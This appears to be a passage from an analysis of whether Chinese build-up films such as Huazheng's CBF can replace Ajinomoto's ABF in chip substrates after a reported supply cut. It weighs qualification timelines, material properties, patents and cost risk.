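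Even if the cut is real, it might not have caused visible losses yet. A substrate maker with 30 days of film in stock in mid-August could cover a 30% shortfall until late November, and one with two months of film could cover it until early March 2027. If substrate makers were supplying AI products first, the first losses would probably be in PC, network or car chips. A company that had only slowed its expansion might have no lost production to report.

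## The case that Chinese films can replace ABF

At least six Chinese companies are working on build-up films. The optimists, mostly Chinese brokers and the film makers, argue that the technical barriers are falling and that Ajinomoto has now given substrate makers a reason to try alternatives. In his August headline, James wrote that the Chinese companies were racing to qualify their films. Broker research that 中财网 summarised on 24 November made a stronger claim, that Chinese film was moving from expectation to real volume (实质放量).

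The same summary puts the two leading films at small-batch supply, though, which comes before volume production. "Samples", "verification" and "small batches" in these reports refer to particular steps in qualification, some of which are years away from a large order.

### From a sample to a large order

A new film normally goes through six steps. The durations are rough estimates.

1. The film maker sends samples, and the substrate maker's laboratory measures their dielectric loss, expansion and grip on copper. If a number is off, the film maker changes the recipe and sends more. This takes one to three months if few changes are needed.
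2. The substrate maker runs the film through its production line, adjusts the presses, lasers and chemical baths to suit it, and counts the defects. This takes three to nine months.
3. Engineers solder chips or dummy chips to the finished substrates and put them through reliability tests, which take three to six months with preparation and analysis.
4. The chip company tests its own product on the substrates and decides whether to approve the film for that product. This takes six to twelve months.
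5. The substrate maker buys small batches for six to twelve months, to see whether the film stays the same from one delivery to the next.
6. The substrate maker places volume orders.

The first five steps add up to 19–42 months, which roughly matches the usual two to four years for processors and AI chips. ABF took about three years, from the first approach in 1996 to adoption in 1999.

The reliability tests simulate years of use in a few weeks. For heat and humidity, laboratories keep the package at 130 °C and 85% relative humidity for 96 hours, or at 85 °C and the same humidity for 1,000 hours. They often apply a voltage between neighbouring wires, because copper can creep through damp resin and cause a short circuit. For thermal cycling, they heat and cool the package between about −55 and 125 °C, often 1,000 times, to find vias and joints that crack. For warpage, they heat it to soldering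 temperature, around 260 °C, and measure how far it bends.

Spending more can't shorten these tests much. A thousand-hour test takes about six weeks, and a thousand cycles at two an hour take about three weeks. If the parts fail, the film maker may have to change the recipe and return to the sample stage.

Chip companies also want evidence that the film is consistent from roll to roll. The usual rule for car chips is to test 77 parts from each of three production lots and accept no failures. If 1% of parts were faulty, the chance of all 231 passing would be 0.99²³¹, or about 10%, so if all 231 pass, a company can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Testing 231 large AI substrates, at 0.138 m² of film each, would use only 32 m².

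"Small-batch supply" can therefore mean very little film. A thousand of those substrates need about 138 m², while Leading alone appears to have used about 380,000 m² in 2025.

### Huazheng's CBF

Huazheng New Material (华正新材), a Hangzhou company, mainly makes copper-clad laminates, the base material of ordinary circuit boards. Its build-up film, CBF, has the longest public record of the Chinese films. Huazheng started the project in 2022 with a research institute in Shenzhen. In its annual report for that year, the company wrote that substrate makers, packaging companies and chip companies had begun testing CBF for use with CPUs and GPUs, and that the tests were going well. The passage appears in a May 2023 broker note, *CBF 材料阶段性突破，CCL 周期修复可期*, whose title describes CBF's progress as an interim breakthrough.

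Huazheng still treats the film as a development project in its own filings. In the summary of its latest annual report, 华正新材's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the company describes CBF as a material it has focused on developing in recent years and writes that the film "can be applied" (可应用于) to processors, power-management chips and camera motors. The summary gives sales volumes for laminates, heat-conducting materials and two kinds of composite, but none for CBF. Huazheng's list of products that have gradually reached stable production and delivery includes its BT materials, which go into simpler substrates, but not CBF.

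华正新材 repeated its description of CBF in its *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2026), a prospectus dated July, just before the reported cut. It plans to raise up to 1.2 billion yuan, with 1 billion for a laminate factory, 200 million for working capital, and nothing set aside for build-up film.

The prospectus is better evidence than a broker note. Huazheng's directors are legally liable for false statements in it, and they had good reason to mention a film that was selling to makers of processor substrates, because it would have helped sell the shares. The missing sales figure doesn't prove that there were no sales, which could have been too small to mention. If Chinese films met 5% of mainland demand in 2025, their combined sales were between 90,000 and 150,000 m². At the price Leading paid for ABF, that was worth 26 to 43 million yuan, at most 1% of Huazheng's revenue of 4.37 billion yuan.

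The clearest report of a sale is for phone parts rather than processor substrates. On 2 September 中财网 wrote that the main Chinese substrate makers were testing CBF, and that Huazheng was delivering small batches of a version called CBF-RCC for voice-coil motors in phones. RCC stands for resin-coated copper, which is film already attached to copper foil. A voice-coil motor moves the lens of a phone camera, and its circuit is far simpler than a processor's substrate. The deliveries suggest that Huazheng can make film consistently enough for a paying customer, but they don't show that CBF has passed the tests for FC-BGA substrates.

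Zhongtai's analysts said in November that CBF was in small-batch supply, but they did not name the customers or the film's use. They may have meant the first deliveries for FC-BGA substrates, which would be real progress since September, or they may have meant deliveries for the camera motors.

The September summary also repeats a broker's view that Huazheng's production line at Qingshanhu, in Hangzhou, can already deliver in volume. That is plausible. One machine coating a half-metre-wide sheet at an assumed five metres a minute would make about 1.2 million m² in 330 days of continuous running, more than the 0.5 to 0.9 million m² a year that the mainland would lose from a 30% cut. If Huazheng has a line like that, getting approvals is more pressing than building another factory.

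### Niufeisi's NBF

Niufeisi (纽菲斯), an unlisted Shenzhen company, belongs to Lotus Holdings (莲花控股, or Lianhua), which is best known for monosodium glutamate. Lotus followed Ajinomoto from seasoning into chip packaging, but did so by acquisition.

Zhongtai says Niufeisi is supplying its film, NBF, in small batches. 中财网 reports that Lotus, through Niufeisi, has entered the supply chains of leading substrate and circuit-board makers, which could mean anything from samples to regular orders.

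The most specific claims come from an anonymous investor, 股友iNmKZA (2026), who wrote on the Guba forum on 29 November that Niufeisi was in mass production and supplying Unimicron and Shennan Circuits. Unimicron would be a notable customer because it is one of the world's leading makers of FC-BGA substrates and owns Qunze, the largest supplier on the mainland. But Unimicron also makes ordinary circuit boards and simpler substrates, and the investor does not specify which products contain the film.

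According to the same post, Lotus paid between 92.5 and 103 million yuan in April for 46% to 51% of Niufeisi. Both ends of that range imply a valuation of about 200 million yuan. Mainland substrate makers spend roughly 500 to 860 million yuan a year on build-up film, so a secure supplier to Unimicron and Shennan should have been worth more. If the price is right, Niufeisi's sales were probably still small in April, which fits Zhongtai's "small-batch supply" better than the forum's "mass production".

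### The other four

Shengyi Technology (生益科技), whose film is called SIF, may be the strongest competitor in the long run. It is one of the world's four largest laminate makers and had revenue of 28.4 billion yuan in 2025, six and a half times Huazheng's, according to Huazheng's prospectus. It can afford years of failed trials, and it already sells other materials to circuit-board makers.

Hongchang Electronic (宏昌电子) makes epoxy resin, one of the main ingredients of build-up film. In 2023 it agreed to develop build-up film with WaferChem, a Taiwanese company that has its own film. Hongchang's version is called GBF. In August, 中财网 cited SIF and GBF as signs of steady progress but gave no stage, customer or sales figure for either.

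Two unlisted companies in Guangdong, Yipasi (伊帕思) and Yinghua (盈骅), have sent samples for testing, according to Zhongtai.

| Company | Film | Furthest stage reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huazheng | CBF | Trials at substrate makers; small batches for camera motors | Company filings on development and testing, broker research on deliveries |
| Niufeisi | NBF | Small batches, use not given | Broker research |
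| Shengyi | SIF | Not given | Market note |
| Hongchang | GBF | Not given | Market note |
| Yipasi | Not named | Samples | Broker research |
| Yinghua | Not named | Samples | Broker research |

None of the six appears to have announced since August that a processor or AI chip company has approved its film. Brokers report progress on expansion, copper adhesion and dielectric constant but give no values. Huazheng calls CBF's electrical properties excellent but gives no figure for dielectric loss, which is needed to tell whether CBF competes with an older ABF grade such as GX92 or with GL, the grade for AI chips.

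### What the optimists stand to gain

Huazheng benefits directly from a high share price because it is about to sell shares. In an example in its prospectus, it raises the 1.2 billion yuan by issuing 8.84 million shares at an assumed price of 135.73 yuan, which adds 5.6% to the number outstanding. At half that price, it would have to issue twice as many shares, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

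Even so, Huazheng warned investors in June that its high-end laminates for AI brought in a fairly small part of its revenue and that certifying such products was difficult, slow and uncertain, according to 每日经济新闻's *8天5板华正新材：应用于AI算力领域高端覆铜板产品营收占比相对有限* (2026). Its shares had just risen by the daily limit five times in eight trading days. The warning concerned laminates, which Huazheng has made for more than 20 years, and it has much less experience with build-up film.

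Brokers earn commission when their clients trade, and a material that China can hardly buy elsewhere gives those clients an appealing reason to buy shares. In April *护航国产算力，锐利涨价品种* (2026), a broker's first report on Huazheng, rated the shares a "buy" and mentioned CBF in its opening point. The research that 中财网 summarised in September placed both listed companies ahead, Huazheng in testing and Lotus with a first-mover advantage in bringing its film to market.

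Estimates on the forums became unrealistic. The August post in which 择时选股顺势而为 cited a profit forecast of 2 billion yuan for Huazheng also valued the company at 60 billion. Its market value had been about 27 billion in late July, and its 2025 profit, excluding one-off gains, was 66 million. Build-up film could not raise profit to 2 billion, because the entire mainland market for it is worth less than 1 billion yuan a year. The profit would have to come almost entirely from laminates.

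These interests are a reason to discount the brokers' enthusiastic language, but the progress they report is modest enough to be believable. They say Huazheng's film has got only as far as camera motors, for example, and an analyst inventing good news would probably have claimed more.

### Sekisui got there first

The optimists' best precedent is Sekisui Chemical, a Japanese plastics company whose build-up film of silica-filled epoxy does the same job as ABF. According to 中金在线, Zhongtai's analysts report that makers of high-end FC-BGA substrates use the film at scale, and they name Toppan in Japan and Nan Ya in Taiwan as buyers. The analysts conclude that Ajinomoto's patents and know-how can be overcome.

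Sekisui shows that a second company can make a film good enough for this market, but its progress has been slow. It was applying for patents on epoxy and silica insulation for build-up boards by 2009. If Ajinomoto's share is over 95%, Sekisui and all other suppliers together hold less than 5% some 17 years later. Sekisui also had advantages that Huazheng lacks, including long experience with precision films and a home market with many leading substrate makers.

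Sekisui's small share may be due less to its film than to substrate makers, most of whom had no need for a second supplier while Ajinomoto filled all their orders. If so, its record is a poor guide to how fast a Chinese company could grow during a shortage.

Sekisui would probably struggle to fill the gap alone. Zhongtai's demand figures imply that all of Ajinomoto's rivals together sold at most 0.9 million m² in 2025. To replace the film the mainland would lose in a 30% cut, Sekisui would have to send mainland customers more than half of that amount, and possibly all of it, on top of what it already sells there. If ABF is short everywhere, Sekisui's customers in Japan and Taiwan would also want any extra film.

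Sekisui's film could enter the mainland most easily through Nan Ya, whose engineers already know how to process it, though they would probably have to repeat some tests at the company's Kunshan plant. Other mainland manufacturers would have to qualify the film, just as they would a Chinese one. Sekisui's film also offers little protection if the cut was political, because a Japanese government order would presumably apply to Sekisui as well.

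### State support

Chinese policy favours the film makers in general terms. Huazheng's prospectus lists 13 national policies. The five-year plan published in March 2026 calls for faster breakthroughs in specialised materials. In its proposals for that plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee promised a push along the whole supply chain in integrated circuits and advanced materials. Huazheng describes this push elsewhere as involving "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施). An industrial catalogue from December 2023 puts package substrates and high-performance laminates in the category the government encourages.

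Huazheng does not mention build-up film in its summaries of these policies, and it reports no grant for CBF in the prospectus. Its clearest benefit is a general one, certification as a high-technology enterprise, which normally lowers a company's income tax rate from 25% to 15%.

Since 2017 the Chinese government has subsidised insurance for the first commercial use of new materials on an official list, paying most of the premium. If a listed material is defective, the insurer compensates the customer. This could help more than a research grant to the film maker, because it reduces a substrate maker's risk in putting an unproven film into an expensive board. Huazheng's summary of the 2024 list mentions carbon-fibre composites and glass fibre but not build-up film, so it is unclear whether buyers of CBF would qualify.

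### Why a cut changes the buyer's sums

Before the cut, testing a Chinese film made little commercial sense. Film accounts for about a tenth of the cost of a substrate, by Palliser's estimate, so a film 30% cheaper than ABF would save 3% of that cost. The possible loss from lower yield was much larger. If a new film lowered each layer's chance of being good from 99% to 98%, the yield of an 18-layer board would fall from 83% to 70%, and each good board would cost 20% more to make. Even a drop to about 98.8% per layer would cancel the saving.

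Now suppose that a plant can start 100 boards a day but has ABF for only 70. Before the cut, using Chinese film for 30 of the 100 boards would have produced about 21 good boards, four fewer than ABF. After the cut, the plant has no ABF for those 30 boards, so using Chinese film adds about 21 good boards. The film therefore becomes worth using without any improvement in its quality, provided that the price of a good board covers the cost of starting 1.44 boards.

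The substrate maker can sell those 21 boards only after the chip company has approved the film. But the cut also makes the trials cheaper, because it leaves empty places on the line. Test panels can fill them without displacing panels that would have earned money, so the maker pays only for materials and engineers' time.

A second film is also worth having as insurance. Leading's FC-BGA sales were about 960 million yuan in 2025. Losing 30% of those sales for a year would cost it about 58 million yuan, assuming a 20% margin. Spending 10 million yuan on qualifying a second film would pay off if the film had more than about a one-in-six chance of preventing that loss. Few managers would have put the chance that high before August, but those who received the reported notice might.

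An anonymous forum essay made a similar argument within days of the first reports. In a version that 坚持双突破 (2026) shared on 16 August, the writer argued that Chinese film had gone from an optional upgrade to a necessity for supply security, and that chip demand was forcing substrate makers to adopt new materials much faster. The writer also claimed that Ajinomoto had cut supplies of AI-grade film by 30% and raised some prices by up to 50%, and that leading Chinese substrate makers had idle lines as a result. The idle lines are hard to believe, because a notice sent in August is unlikely to have exhausted any substrate maker's stocks by the 16th.

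Chinese film could be useful even if it never went into AI chips. If AI chips use half of the mainland's film, a Chinese film approved for around 60% of the ordinary products would offset the whole cut. Ordinary processors and network chips tolerate more signal loss than AI chips do, and their smaller boards have fewer layers that can go wrong. This is the most practical route to replacing ABF, though the optimists write more about GPUs.

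Plants have less incentive to use Chinese film if their foreign parent groups can supply them. The incentive is also weaker for plants with many customers outside the mainland, since an American chip company has little reason to approve a Chinese film. Chinese-owned substrate makers need a Chinese film most, but in August 中财网 reported that Shenzhen Fastprint was producing FC-BGA substrates in small batches and that customers were still testing Shennan Circuits' products.

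A substrate maker that has not yet settled on a process can design it around a Chinese film from the start, and a Chinese chip company can approve the film and the substrate together. But if a substrate fails, engineers have to work out whether the film or the factory was to blame. A substrate maker trying to win its first big customer may prefer ABF because nobody will question it.

Timing is the other difficulty. By the shortest durations above, a film that entered line trials in August 2026 would be ready for volume orders in about February 2028. Huazheng has been testing CBF for years and may be further along. If CBF was ready to begin reliability tests in August, it could be ready for volume orders around November 2027. If Ajinomoto restores full deliveries before then, the substrate maker would use its idle line capacity for ABF boards, and each test of a Chinese film would again displace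 boards that it could have sold.

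## The case that ABF will stay hard to replace

Sceptics doubt that a substrate maker that wants a second film will soon find one that works. Li's comparison with lithography machines sums up their view. Zhongtai's analysts expect Chinese films to succeed, but according to 中金在线 they also list formidable barriers: a recipe that balances many properties, precise filler and coating, more than a hundred patents, and close ties with everyone from raw-material suppliers to chip designers.

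Some of these barriers look lower than the analysts suggest. Chinese films come close to ABF's older grades in published measurements, and Ajinomoto's first film patents have expired. The economic barrier is harder to overcome, because a chip company that switches films risks thousands of dollars of silicon to save a dollar or two.

### Why the properties conflict

Silica hardly expands when heated, so adding more of it lowers a film's thermal expansion. *Study on Signal Loss of Substrate Based on Build-Up Film Material*, a paper by Kong, Zhong and colleagues from two research institutes in Shenzhen, reports that the silica content of ABF rose from 38% by weight in the GX series to 72% in GL. Silica is denser than resin (about 2.2 g/cm³ against 1.2), so by volume the increase was from 25% to 58%. Thermal expansion roughly halved, from 39 ppm/K in GX92 to 20 in GL.

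Adding more silica also makes the resin flow less easily during lamination. The Krieger–Dougherty equation, a standard formula for suspensions, multiplies the viscosity of the liquid by (1 − φ/φₘ)^(−2.5φₘ). Here φ is the particles' share of the volume, and φₘ is the share at which they jam together, about 0.64 for spheres of equal size. At 25% silica the mixture is about twice as viscous as the resin alone, and at 58% it is about 44 times as viscous. Film makers can reduce the problem by mixing particle sizes, so that small spheres fill the gaps between large ones. If that raises the jamming point to 0.74, the factor at 58% silica falls from 44 to 17.

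The same conflict appears in Kong and colleagues' measurements of three Chinese films. The film with the lowest expansion, 20 ppm/K, has a minimum melt viscosity of 82 Pa·s, compared with 26 Pa·s for the film with the highest expansion, 36 ppm/K. The low-expansion film is also more brittle. It breaks after stretching 2.2%, while the high-expansion film stretches 5.1% before breaking.

Silica also affects insulation. *Resin Composition* (Nakamura, Tsurui and Tatsumi, 2017), an Ajinomoto patent, describes the problem in very thin films. More silica reduces warping during soldering, but current can leak along the surfaces where particles touch, and the film fills the spaces around embedded components less well. Changing the particle size doesn't solve this, because a size that improves filling worsens insulation, and vice versa.

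The chemistry that helps a film stick to copper also increases signal loss. The GX series uses a phenol hardener, which leaves hydroxyl groups in the cured resin. These groups are polar, which helps copper stick, but they also move in a changing electric field and turn part of the signal into heat. GL uses an ester hardener that leaves far fewer of them. A film maker could restore the grip by roughening the surface, but Kong and colleagues' simulations show that roughness of 0.1 to 0.3 µm increases losses in the copper at frequencies above about 5 GHz.

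Drilling gets harder too. Silica needs much more heat to vaporise than resin does, so a laser can leave silica particles sticking out of the wall of a hole, which matters more as holes get smaller.

A rival can burn off ABF's resin to measure the silica content and use a microscope to measure the particle sizes. It is harder to work out how Ajinomoto treats the surface of the silica so that the particles mix evenly, or in what order it adds the ingredients.

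### Chinese films against ABF grades

The films in Kong and colleagues' early 2024 paper are probably versions of Huazheng's product. The paper calls them CBF, the name Huazheng uses. Huazheng's research partner is in Shenzhen, and Huazheng (华正新材) lists a subsidiary there whose name includes the usual abbreviation for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The table compares the paper's films with the ABF grades in Ajinomoto Fine-Techno's 2021 data sheet.

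| Film | Thermal expansion (ppm/K) | Glass transition (°C) | Dielectric constant | Dielectric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABF GX92 | 39 | 168 | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| CBF-018 | 36 | 185 | 3.37 | 0.014 |
| ABF GXT31 | 23 | 172 | 3.4 | 0.014 |
| CBF-014 | 29 | 178 | 3.33 | 0.011 |
| ABF GZ41 | 20 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.0074 |
| CBF-007 | 20 | 201 | 3.39 | 0.008 |
| ABF GL | 20 | 171 | 3.3 | 0.0044 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to CBF because its electrical figures are for 10 GHz and ABF's for 5.8 GHz, and losses in such resins usually rise a little with frequency. The laboratories may also have measured the glass transition differently.

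Even so, CBF-018 beats GX92 on expansion and loss, and CBF-007 nearly matches GZ41. None of the three comes close to GL. Over a 4 cm wire at 28 GHz, a signal would lose about 1.5 decibels in CBF-007 and 0.8 in GL, so about 71% of its power would arrive with CBF-007 and 83% with GL.

Better board design could make up some of that difference. In Kong and colleagues' simulation of a via passing through several layers, about a third to a half of the signal's power bounced back at most frequencies between 10 and 60 GHz, and changing the film had little effect. A chip company with a slightly lossy film could gain more from redesigning its vias than from waiting for a better film. But redesigning a via doesn't reduce the loss along a straight wire, where the film matters most.

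The table also omits some properties that could rule a film out. Kong and colleagues give no figures for adhesion to copper, insulation in damp heat or variation between batches. A 2023 broker note reported good progress in tests of CBF for processors, and by early 2024 the film's basic properties were close to those of older ABF grades. Yet as of December 2026, nobody appears to have announced that a processor maker had approved it. Either CBF fails on a property missing from the table, or it is good enough and buyers have had too little reason to switch.

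### Filler and coating

Zhongtai gives two tolerances for the filler, though neither is a very good measure of the real difficulty. Film makers must grade the particles to within 0.5 µm, and an error of more than 10% in the proportion of filler upsets the film's electrical properties.

In the patent by Nakamura and colleagues, the filler particles average 0.05 to 0.35 µm across, so a tolerance of 0.5 µm would be larger than the average particle. The 0.5 µm figure may refer to an older film with coarser filler, or to the largest particle allowed.

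Stray large silica particles are a more believable problem. The patent covers insulation as thin as 6 µm between two copper layers, and a single 5 µm particle would nearly bridge that gap. If the particles are 0.3 µm across and fill 58% of the volume, one square millimetre of a 6 µm layer holds about 250 million of them. The silica supplier has to remove nearly every oversized particle, and the film maker has to keep the small ones from clumping.

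The 10% figure is not much of a barrier, since any chemical factory can weigh powder more accurately than that. Adding 10% too much silica to a GL-like recipe would change the dielectric constant by only about 1%, but it would make the melt about a third more viscous, so lamination would suffer first.

Zhongtai says the coating die must have a surface roughness of 0.1 µm or less and that Chinese equipment does not meet this requirement. The die is a steel block with a long, narrow slot, through which a pump pushes varnish onto a moving plastic film. Toolmakers elsewhere routinely polish steel to 0.1 µm, so at least one Chinese company could probably do it too.

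Keeping the slot the same width from end to end is more demanding. The flow of a simple liquid through a slot varies with the cube of the gap. If the gap is 200 µm, an error of 1 µm at one end makes the film there about 1.5% thicker or thinner, while a bump of 0.1 µm changes it by 0.15%. Silica-filled varnish is even more sensitive, because it usually becomes less viscous as it flows faster.

A Chinese film maker could also import a better die, or pay an experienced company to do the coating. Ajinomoto relied on an outside coater in 2012. Coating equipment is therefore a serious barrier only if foreign suppliers refuse to sell it, which could happen if the dispute between China and Japan gets worse.

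### What the patents cover

A patent normally lasts 20 years from its filing date. *Inter-laminar adhesive film for multi-layer printed wiring board* (Nakamura and Yokota, 1998), the European version of Ajinomoto's founding film patent, was filed in December 1997, so its term ended in 2017. Google Patents lists the American patent of the same title as expired, along with *Process for producing a multi-layer printer wiring board*, an early patent on building up boards layer by layer. *Method of manufacturing multilayered printed wiring board using adhesive film* (Nakamura and Yokota) records that Ajinomoto first filed for a patent on the lamination method in 1999, and that protection should have ended around 2020.

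The basic idea of a dry insulating film is therefore free to use, but later patents cover better recipes. The US patent office granted one of these, *Resin composition for interlayer insulation of multilayer printed wiring board* (Nakamura and Kawai, 2007), in February 2007. It will expire by February 2027 unless it received an extension. The patent on fine filler dates from November 2016 and should last until late 2036. Ajinomoto is still applying for more. Just Drinks describes an application, published in 2024, for a resin sheet containing a stress-relaxing material. If granted, that patent could last into the early 2040s.

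The 2016 patent protects Ajinomoto's recipe at several stages, with claims on the resin, the cured material, the film on its support, the circuit board, the semiconductor device and the method of making the board. If a Chinese film infringed an American patent of this kind, Ajinomoto could try to stop imports of chips that contained it, even if the film maker had never sold anything in the United States.

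But the resin claim covers only films that meet all of its conditions. The film must contain at least 55% filler by weight, with an average particle size of 0.05 to 0.35 µm, and both its moisture permeability and its filler's surface area must fall within set ranges. A film with particles averaging 0.5 µm would avoid this patent. The larger particles would be a handicap in a 6 µm layer, but much less of one in a 30 µm layer, so the patent is easier to avoid in ordinary substrates than in the most advanced ones.

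Sekisui's experience suggests that a company can develop its own build-up film. *Build-up electrical insulation material* (Horiki, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) describes a Sekisui film that combined three properties that tend to conflict. The company later patented a recipe that adds polyimide, a tough, heat-resistant plastic. *Cured body and multilayered substrate* (Hayashi, Baba and Nishimura, 2020) describes a material with regions of one phase, no more than 5 µm long, scattered through another, continuous phase. It is designed to hold copper without a rough surface.

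Owning a patent does not give a company permission to use someone else's. Since Sekisui sells its film at scale, it has presumably either avoided Ajinomoto's patents or reached an agreement with Ajinomoto. A Chinese newcomer would have to avoid Sekisui's patents as well as Ajinomoto's.

Patents also apply only in the countries that grant them. Ajinomoto has probably patented its important inventions in China, but it would have to enforce those patents in Chinese courts, against companies that the government wants to succeed. Patents elsewhere pose little risk to a substrate maker that supplies only Chinese chip companies for the Chinese market, but much more to one with American customers.

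### A head start on the next grade

Ajinomoto works with resin and equipment suppliers, substrate makers and, directly, chip designers, so it can learn years ahead what the next processor will need. By the time a rival matches the current grade of ABF, chip companies may already be testing the next one.

A Chinese company that matched GL at the end of 2026 would still need two to four years of qualification, so it could start selling in volume between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Leading substrates will be much larger by then if Ibiden is right, and their designers will have to choose a film well before production starts. Ajinomoto moved to heavily filled film at least nine years ago, since Kong and colleagues take their figure of 72% silica from a 2017 conference paper.

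Equipment makers also tune their machines to ABF. *Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) ICP Applications*, a web page from the American laser-drill maker MKS, shows sample holes of 50 and 60 µm in three named grades of the film. A substrate maker that buys ABF and an MKS drill can start from settings MKS has already worked out. With a new film, its engineers have to find the settings themselves or persuade MKS to help.

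Ajinomoto's dominance has held back research elsewhere as well. According to Kong and colleagues, few people had studied how the film affects signals, partly because almost all of it came from Ajinomoto and neither factories nor researchers could adjust its properties. A local film removes that obstacle, because a Chinese chip designer can ask Huazheng or its research partner to change the recipe. A small customer may also get more attention from them than from Ajinomoto.

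The head start also matters less for products that don't need the latest grade. Once a substrate maker has qualified a film for a network chip, it can keep using that film for years while Ajinomoto develops a better one for AI processors.

### A few dollars of film under an expensive chip

A large AI substrate contains a little over $5 worth of film at the average price implied by Ajinomoto's sales. A rival that charged 30% less would save the chip company about $1.60 per processor if the substrate maker passed on the whole saving.

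Assuming the memory, processor dies and assembly cost $6,000 per package, a film failure after assembly would lose all of that. The saving would disappear if the cheaper film ruined one more package in every 3,750. To be 90% confident that the failure rate was below that, the chip company would have to test about 8,600 packages without a single failure. Testing the usual 231 parts can only show that the rate is below 1%, and a 1% failure rate would cost $60 per package, nearly 40 times the saving.

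The price of the film is uncertain, but a higher price would hardly change the result. Fleischer (2024), in *ABF Remains a Critical Failure Point for IC Packaging Supply Chain*, cites an investment firm's forecast that the ABF market would grow from $832.5 million in 2020 to $3.01 billion in 2028. At a steady growth rate, the market would be about $1.6 billion in 2024, or $112 per square metre on Zhongtai's estimate of demand. This is about three times the price implied by Ajinomoto's sales, perhaps because the forecast includes more than film. Even at that price, a 30% discount would save less than $5 per processor, and one extra failure in 1,300 would cancel the saving.

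Some failures, such as short circuits from copper migration, may take years to appear, when the processor is already running in a customer's data centre. The chip company then has to replace the processor and explain why it switched from a material that had worked since 1999.

Newspim describes Ajinomoto's restraint on prices as a way to make its ABF monopoly last. Even free film would save an AI chip company only about $5 per processor, so a rival cannot win customers by charging less.

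A shortage makes an unproven film more worth the risk, because a chip company with no ABF for a package would otherwise have nothing to sell. Suppose a package costs $6,000 to make and sells for $16,000. The company would still make money if half the packages failed, as long as it found the failures in its own tests before shipping.

That argument is weaker for Chinese AI chips, because their makers probably have more trouble getting dies and memory than film. A failed package would waste the dies and memory that limit their output. These chipmakers therefore have good reason to keep using ABF while they can get enough of it, and to let makers of cheaper chips try the Chinese films first.

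Customers' reluctance to switch would also protect a Chinese film once it was in use. 华正新材 tells investors that customers rarely change a laminate supplier after certifying it. If the same is true of build-up film, customers who replace ABF in a product during a shortage may never switch that product back.

### Small boards and large ones

A film can be good enough for a PC processor and still be unusable in a large AI substrate, because a larger area of film is more likely to contain a flaw. Suppose a new film averages one fatal flaw, such as an oversized grain or a speck of dust, per square metre. If the flaws are scattered at random, the share of substrates with at least one flaw is 1 − e^(−A), where A is the area of film in each substrate in square metres.

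| Substrate | Film in each board | Boards with a fatal flaw | Bow at the same curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm square, 4 layers a side | 0.013 m² | 1.3% | 1 |
| 80 mm square, 9 layers a side | 0.115 m² | 11% | 4 times |
| 110 mm square, 12 layers a side | 0.29 m² | 25% | 7.6 times |

A substrate maker could accept the first result, but the other two would be ruinous. Keeping losses from flaws to 1% on the 110 mm board would require film with no more than one flaw in about 29 m².

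The last column of the table concerns warping. For a given curvature, the height of the bow grows with the square of the board's width, so a mismatch in expansion that hardly matters on a small board can pull solder joints apart on a large one. *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (Uko, 2026) reports that the growing size of AI packages is creating technical bottlenecks as well as supply problems. A film that would have been acceptable for last year's AI chips may not be good enough for next year's larger packages.

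Small boards are also cheaper to experiment with. If the parts in a PC processor cost $100, a film 30% cheaper would save about 15 cents per processor, and one extra failure in roughly 700 would cancel that saving. Testing about 1,600 packages would be enough to check whether the film stays below that limit, and would use only about 20 m² of film.

Zhongtai forecasts that this easier market, uses other than AI, will need 13.2 million m² of film in 2028, more than four times what the mainland appears to use for all purposes today. Zhongtai also reports small deliveries of copper-backed build-up film for 1.6-terabit optical modules, which link machines in data centres, though 中金在线's summary does not name the supplier.

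The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for AI processors than for ABF as a whole. CBF-018 and CBF-007 already have most of the published properties a PC or network chip would need, and success in those chips would give Huazheng the production record that makers of larger chips want. But Ajinomoto expects servers and network equipment to account for 75–85% of its ABF in the 2030 financial year. It could lose much of its PC business and still supply most of the film that AI chips need.

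### Glass cores

Several companies want to replace the resin-and-cloth core of the substrate with a sheet of glass, which is flatter and stiffer. The fine wiring on either side of the core would still need insulating layers, and build-up film is the obvious material for them. *Advanced Low Df Dry Film Build-up Material on Glass Panel* (2021), a paper on high-frequency filters, describes one such combination and reports that the film kept insulating through more than 300 hours of heat, humidity and voltage.

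Glass cores would probably increase demand for film, as Zhongtai expects, because a stiffer core makes it practical to build larger substrates with more layers. The film would also have to meet stricter requirements. Glass for chip packages typically expands by 3 to 9 ppm/K, well below GL's 20, and the mismatch creates stress that can crack the glass at its edges.

A switch to glass cores could help a rival, because every supplier, including Ajinomoto, would have to requalify its film on the new core. But chip companies would already be taking a risk on the glass, and many would prefer not to risk a new film as well.
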